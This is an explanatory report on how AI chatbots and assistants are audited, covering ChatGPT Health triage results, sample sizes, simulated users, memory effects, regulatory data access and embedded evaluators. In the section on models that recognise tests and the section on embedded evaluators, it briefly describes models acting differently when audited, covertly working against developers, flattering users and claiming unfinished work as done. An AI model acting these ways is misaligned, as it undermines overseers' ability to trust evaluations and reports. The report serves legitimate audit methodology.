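In the comparison across profiles, ChatGPT Health's advice changed in 13.3% of responses to borderline cases when friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Most of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the audit could not rule out a meaningful one. The under-treatment rate was 2.7 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points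 lower to 14 points higher.

One comparison involved a patient with suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood test results. Blood tests have no bearing on whether such a patient needs a crisis line. A patient who saw no banner would not have known that a slightly different message would have produced one, so he could not have complained that it was missing.

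### How many queries an audit needs

Small biases take many queries to detect. Suppose two pension funds are equally good, so a fair assistant should recommend each half the time, but this one recommends the first fund 55% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the lean, a version of the formula for trials gives the number of queries needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 785

With only 100 queries, chance typically moves the observed share by 5 percentage points, as much as the lean does, and the auditor would detect the lean only about one time in six. To compare a profile that gets 50% with one that gets 55%, an auditor would need about 1,560 queries for each. Fewer will do if both profiles ask the same questions and tend to get the same answers.

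The formula assumes that the queries are independent. If the auditor asks 157 different questions five times each, she also has 785 answers, but repeated answers to the same question tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.5, she should divide 785 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3, which gives the equivalent of about 262 independent answers. If the assistant always gives the same reply to the same words, repeating a question adds no information.

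The 52% figure comes from 64 emergency responses covering only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-rated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it did not under-rate the emergency in any of 128 responses. If all six conditions count equally, the under-rating rate is about 17%. The audit is strong evidence that ChatGPT Health handled this asthma case badly, but much weaker evidence about how it handles emergencies in general.

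Repetition still mattered. ChatGPT Health correctly answered only one of the 16 versions of the symptom-only asthma case, and that was the plain reference version. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that ChatGPT Health under-rated one emergency in four on the reference versions alone.

### Weighting the results by real use

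Auditors usually include many difficult cases, because easy ones reveal few errors. An audit's overall error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often users encounter errors. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 30% of hard queries and 1% of easy ones. The error rate in an audit split evenly between the two would be 15.5%. If only 2% of real queries are hard, users encounter errors in about 1.6% of answers (0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%).

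The mix can also lead a developer that relies on the unweighted audit to release the worse of two versions. If an update halves the error rate on hard queries to 15% but doubles it on easy ones to 2%, the audit's error rate falls from 15.5% to 8.5%, while the rate for users rises from 1.6% to about 2.3%.

The weights have to come from usage logs, which are good for this purpose because they show roughly how many people ask about drugs, for example. The auditor should also report the hard queries separately, since an average error rate of 1.6% can include questions with a 30% chance of a wrong answer. Separate reporting is especially important if hard questions tend to be the ones with the most at stake.

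Comparisons between systems are safer when all of them answer the same questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded test of three models on the same questions about breathing and the lungs. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in four of 50 responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. Differences in the cases cannot explain that order, but with only 50 responses per model, chance could explain some of the gaps. ChatGPT-5.5's result does not show progress over ChatGPT Health's failures on asthma, because the cases were different.

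### When the format changes the score

An audit can also go wrong because its questions are unlike what users type. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message, to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question, and to state its confidence. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much such instructions matter. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they gave six other models the reference versions of the same 60 cases, changing the format but not the medical facts.

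| Format | Answers within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter required | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write, one letter required | 84.4% | 21% |

The formats made little difference to overall accuracy, but the models under-rated emergencies three times as often when they could answer freely. However, every free reply scored as under-rating an emergency had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no option between "emergency department now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", and the language models that scored these replies chose the less urgent option. Across all the cases, 60% of free replies also asked the patient to check or report something that would determine whether they needed more urgent care, and a real conversation would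 have continued from there.

In a separate experiment with the team's own asthma case, the letter format caused the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free replies but in none of the 25 replies where it had to pick a letter. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed nearly the same difference, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. So neither format is reliably stricter, and an auditor who uses only one cannot tell how much of the error rate comes from the format.

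The answer key was also less certain than it seemed. A physician who did not know the scores reviewed a small sample of replies, chosen to include many hard ones. When the physician looked again at the 15 most disputed, their own recommendation fell within the accepted range for only six. An audit should have clinicians from outside the team answer the cases before any model does, and should drop or mark those on which they disagree.

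### What people leave out

A chatbot that scores well on written cases may not do as well when users have to describe the case themselves. In the triage audit, the patient with asthma reports exactly how often he has used his inhaler, whereas a frightened man at home may write only that his chest feels tight. The Oxford trial gives reason for this caution, since a chatbot did not help the public assess medical scenarios.

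Information can get lost between the user and the chatbot in either direction. The man may not know to mention the inhaler, and the chatbot may not ask. Its reply may tell him to call an ambulance if the inhaler fails, but only as the fifth of eight suggestions, and he may choose to rest instead. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people under-reported their symptoms and misapplied correct advice, and they conclude that their audit, if anything, overstated how well ChatGPT Health performs. That conclusion is less certain than they suggest, because their instructions also prevented the system from asking about missing details.

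Testing with real people, as the Oxford team did, is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a second language model play the user. The simulated user can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and researchers can instruct it to leave out specific details.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users tend to be easier for a system to serve than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The customer-service agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more details at once and seldom expressed anger. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite,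 compared with 15% of people's.

In conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check of the end state, 71% of participants thought the agent had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues treat this mainly as a fault in the check, which cannot recognise a correct refusal or an alternative solution. But some of these participants may have believed an agent that had failed them, and an audit that replaced the check with users' opinions would miss these cases.

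An agent can have similar average success rates with simulated and real users but very different rates on particular tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent had succeeded half the time overall with simulated customers. With real American customers, it succeeded 45% of the time. But on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with real ones, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39% of the time. The team had grouped the tasks using just five simulated runs of each, so the agent had probably failed every run of some tasks by chance, which would account for part of the gap between 0% and 31%.

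The simulated results also matched those of Standard American English speakers much better than those of African American Vernacular English speakers. Agents succeeded with 51% of the first group and 39% of the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%. A developer that tested only with simulated customers would not have seen this difference between the groups.

The most serious problem for detecting hidden harm is that a simulated user may know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used about 1,800 real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with one from a simulator. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model, objected after 27.1% of each.

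The simulator reacted to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that was judged incorrect, real users objected 12% of the time and the simulator 58%, often by correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. If a simulator like this played the man with the statin, it might well point out that the two drugs interact. The chatbot would then apologise, and the audit would record the mistake as corrected during the conversation.

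The exact figures are uncertain because Huang had a language model judge both the objections and the correctness of the beliefs, and did not plan the comparison by correctness in advance. The simulators also varied, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 adjusting to being challenged about as much as people did but objecting far more often overall.

Better instructions have helped only a little. When Huang told the simulator to use only the knowledge its user had shown, its rate of objecting to endorsed mistakes fell from 57% to 41%, still far above the human rate. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and that no change of prompt made them hard to tell apart from people. Some simulators get the direction of an effect wrong. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that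 in one privacy test, some simulated users disclosed less when they had explicit control over their data, whereas real people disclose more.

Simulators are still useful for finding failures. If a chatbot gives a simulated patient dangerous advice, the same advice would be dangerous for a real patient. Simulators are less reliable for estimating how often people would get such advice, notice it or act on it. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators, then repeating a smaller set with people that includes easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the two sets of results differ on which system is better, the auditor should rely on the results from people.

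### Accounts with a history

Most audits use fresh accounts, which makes them repeatable. But many assistants now remember past conversations and adapt to the user, so somebody who has talked to one for a year may get different answers than an auditor would with a new account. Cha argues in a position paper that such audits can miss harms that arise only as a system adapts. Cha reports no new measurements but cites research in which personalisation changed a model's results even on standard benchmarks. ChatGPT's memory sometimes worsened its flattery in April 2025.

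Cha proposes letting users mark a reply as harmful during the conversation, explain why if they wish, and see how others have described similar experiences. Taking part would be voluntary, because otherwise the people the system serves badly would have to do most of the work and disclose the most about themselves. Users' reports could reveal that a joke or an assumption offends some users and not others, which no answer key would show. But Cha limits the argument to harms that users can identify themselves. Users would not mark harms they don't notice, such as an assistant gradually learning to agree with them about everything.

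A paired test could cover some of those cases. Auditors could recruit long-standing users to ask their assistant the same prepared questions twice, once with its memory on and once with it off, in random order. For each user, the difference in how often the assistant endorsed a bad plan would measure the effect of their history. To protect their privacy, users could remove personal details before sending the replies to be scored. Auditors could also build test accounts through several weeks of scripted conversations. This would be easier to repeat, but the histories would come from simulated users, with all the faults described above.

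### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being audited. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models do this, and the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident expected a scorer to read their transcripts. Audit prompts often contain obvious clues, such as symptoms listed under headings and a request for a one-letter answer from A to D, which few patients would write. Simulated conversation is a subtler clue, but in *AutoSim*'s tests a simple classifier could usually distinguish it from real conversation, so a capable model probably could too.

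If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, an audit that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and any failure an audit does find is more worrying. A test can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. In the asthma experiment, the exam-like format made three models look much worse than they did in free conversation.

Auditors can reduce the clues by using real messages, with the senders' permission, and changing only the detail under test. They can also run each case in both an obviously artificial form and a natural one. A large gap between the two would be a reason to distrust the artificial results, though it would not prove that the model recognized the test, because wording and answer format affect models for other reasons. A developer can also replay a random sample of its users' actual questions to the model and have experts check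 the replies. Those questions contain no signs of an audit, because users wrote them to get answers.

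## Who has the access needed to run these tests

A developer can take its users' real questions from its own logs and replay them to a model. An outside auditor has to write the questions or find users who will share theirs. Trials and audits also need more than questions, and usually no single organisation has everything required.

| What a test may need | Developer | Outside researcher | Regulator | Employer |
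|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of model versions | For all its users | For people it recruits | Not normally | For its own staff |
| Knowledge of what people use the system for | Full logs | Samples from volunteers | Data it has the power to demand | Logs of work accounts, if it keeps them |
| A model version that stays the same | Yes | Only while the developer offers it | Only while the developer offers it | Only while the developer offers it |
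| Contact with users afterwards | Yes | Only people who agreed to it | Rarely | Yes, with its own staff |
| Records of what happened to users | Rarely | With permission | Some, such as a health authority's data | Results of their work |

Developers have nearly all the access these tests require, except to outcomes. Employers often have outcome data, which is why some of the best evidence comes from clinics. Penda Health employed the clinical officers and had treated the patients, so it could give AI Consult to a random half of the officers and phone the patients. But staff may not feel free to refuse a test of how well they work without AI, especially if a manager will see the result.

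Outsiders have particular trouble keeping the model the same during a trial. In a month-long trial of ChatGPT in April 2025, participants would have used the ordinary version, then the flattering one, then the ordinary one again. Researchers can often avoid this by connecting their own software to a fixed, dated version of the model, but they then lose the memory and other features of the app that people use.

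### Panels, browser extensions and donated conversations

Researchers without a developer's help can run experiments with paid participants. The researchers choose the model, assign its instructions at random and contact participants again later, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their persuasion experiments. Paid panels are well suited to testing whether a kind of answer can change people, but less suited to showing how often it does, because the researchers arrange the conversations and participants may not care about the subject.

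Researchers can observe more ordinary use with browser software. Zhao and colleagues used an extension to block AI sites, and similar software can record what people ask and which pages they visit next. An extension could also crudely compare versions by inserting an instruction not to flatter into a random half of users' messages. But extensions don't capture what people do in phone apps, and many people will be reluctant to install one that records everything they type into a chat.

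Users can also donate past conversations. *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, by the journalist Eileen Guo, describes the AI Observatory, which combined seven existing datasets of conversations collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. It has 24,521 conversations from 5,000 people using 52 models. Outsiders can compare this data with companies' own usage reports, which Anka Reuel, one of the project's leaders, says no independent source can corroborate. But it averages only about 470 conversations per model and five per person, too few per person to follow a harm that builds up over months.

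All three methods depend on volunteers, who may be more or less likely than other users to have been harmed. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 10,000 users are seriously dependent on it. If 4% of the other users donate their conversations but only 1% of the dependent ones do, the sample will contain about 392 ordinary users and two dependent ones. Dependence will appear to affect 0.5% of users instead of 2%. Adjusting for age and sex would not correct this. Adjusting for hours of use might, at least in part, but only the developer knows how hours are distributed across all users.

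### Outside studies of a developer's logs

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A team wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the team saw only the resulting categories and their percentages. The contracts allowed the teams to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

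Such data still have the limits of any log. The Oxford team found that warm replies from Claude and positive feelings in users tended to occur in the same conversations, but either may have caused the other. METR's sample allowed it to compare the weeks before and after a model release, but users may have given the new model different tasks. According to Anthropic's published appendix, the pilot also excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it covered little of the use that employers arrange and pay for.

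### Europe's right to request data

In the European Union, access no longer depends entirely on a company's goodwill. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties.

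It was the first designation of an AI assistant, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. If a chatbot is built into a designated social network, the Commission may instead cover it through that network's designation. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* gave Grok as an example. A companion app with a few million users would fall below the threshold for designation, however strongly it affected them.

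It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million users, while many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If regulators disagree, researchers who study emotional reliance may be unable to access the conversations they need.

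Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Paragraph 12 covers data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface, which is useful for studying social network posts but much less so for private chats. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) sets out the procedure. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of relevant commercial interests and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The national regulator where the company is established, Ireland's in the case of ChatGPT, has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a request, so someone who applied in early January 2027 might wait until late April or May.

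Researchers can request data such as people's engagement histories and the results of A/B tests. An outsider with the full results of OpenAI's April 2025 test, for instance, could have checked how strongly users preferred the flattering model.

The research must concern a systemic risk, but the official list of these risks is broad. It includes serious negative consequences for a person's physical or mental well-being, and risks to consumer protection and elections, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Loneliness, bad medical advice and political steering could plausibly qualify.

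But Article 40 only provides access to data. The procedure does not entitle researchers to have OpenAI assign model versions at random or survey its users. A company that has never asked users about loneliness can object that the requested data do not exist. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* notes that researchers also have to request specific data without knowing what a company collects. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, which should help, but the catalogues need not be complete.

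The DSA requires the company to look for harm that nobody has reported. The company must assess the risks its service poses, including those to users' well-being, and pay for independent audits that check whether the assessment was adequate. It does not have to run a randomised trial, so it could base its assessment mostly on complaints and classifier counts. Whether that was enough would depend largely on the auditor.

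Enforcement has been slow even for public data. The European Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to give researchers access to this data.

### Incident reports and information orders

The EU's AI Act mostly depends on somebody noticing a harm. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident, such as one that leads to a death or serious damage to someone's health, once it has established a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The man with the statin would not appear in such a report, because neither he nor his doctor linked his sore muscles to a chatbot. The duty to report may not even apply in his case, because a general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system.

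Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55. They must track and report serious incidents and evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The duty to test covers systemic risks and does not oblige a provider to find out whether ordinary users are losing skills or friends.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols. The count can include users who never complained, but only if the chatbot recognised the danger. If a chatbot fails to show a crisis line, as ChatGPT Health did when the patient's message included normal blood tests, the reported count is lower.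 A low count could mean that few users were at risk or that the chatbot missed many of them. An audit with prepared messages could distinguish the two, but the reporting duty does not require one.

The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to describe their tests. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they measure, test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. The orders did not require new trials, so a company that had never followed up its users could answer by saying so.

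These orders also give information to the FTC, not to the public. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in 2029.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could, in principle, see A/B test results and ask why a company released the version it did, but the published plans are about other risks.

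Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly, but cannot veto the findings. The METR staff cannot see customer data, so they could not use this access to examine what happened to users in their conversations.

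OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The blogger thezvi quotes the company in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* as saying that the first assessments "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. A chatbot that flatters its users because training rewarded flattery might pass that test, since it would not be resisting its developer.

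Some of this work could still be relevant to users. METR will search a large training run for misaligned behaviour, which might include agents claiming to have done work they did not do. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and could point out if they neglected flattery. A later stage may include examining how test results inform release decisions, the step that went wrong in April 2025. None of the assessments described involves following users over time.

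Both companies also choose their evaluators. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named evaluator, and that the two already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said the company's terms made it easy to hide things, thezvi reports. The researchers have inside knowledge but are also in dispute with OpenAI.

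### Arguments against wider access

Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggests two ways to reduce the risk. In a data clean room, researchers analyse records in a controlled environment without taking them away. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures, so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person's data was included.

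The noise added to protect users' privacy makes rare harms harder to count. In a common version of the method, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × k / ε, where k is the most that one person can add to the count and ε sets the strength of the protection (smaller values protect people more). If each user can contribute up to 20 conversations and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 28. That hardly matters for a count of 7,000 troubling conversations, but it makes a count of 30 almost useless. Counting each user only once would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.4.

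Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In its 2023 submission *DSA Preserving fundamental rights when authorities and researchers access data*, the technology industry association CCIA asked for strict limits on what researchers could request. Under Article 40, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a company can ask for a request to be changed if access would endanger confidential information, but it must propose another way to provide the data. Under the Commission's rules, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal. Trade secrecy also seems a weaker objection to research on effects on users than to research on training methods, because a researcher can learn which of two versions left people lonelier without learning how the company built either.

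Anthropic found its pilot of outside research slow and resource-intensive, partly because each dataset needed a legal and privacy review. But some useful tests would cost little. Adding a follow-up survey of 1,570 people per group to an A/B test would cost about $63,000 plus staff time, assuming $20 per response. By comparison, Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide.

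Outsiders may misread the data and cause needless alarm. In Anthropic's pilot, badly worded questions could put conversations in the wrong categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, partly because of privacy protections. A small set of conversations donated by Claude users for this purpose would let researchers check their categories without opening anyone else's chats.

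Testing for many possible harms and publishing only the alarming results can also mislead readers. If a hundred teams each test for a harm that does not exist, about five will find a statistically significant effect by chance. The EU's system partly guards against this by requiring regulators to publish an overview of every data request they send to a company. Readers can then see what researchers set out to study and ask what happened to projects that never reported a result, but there is no such public list for companies' internal experiments.
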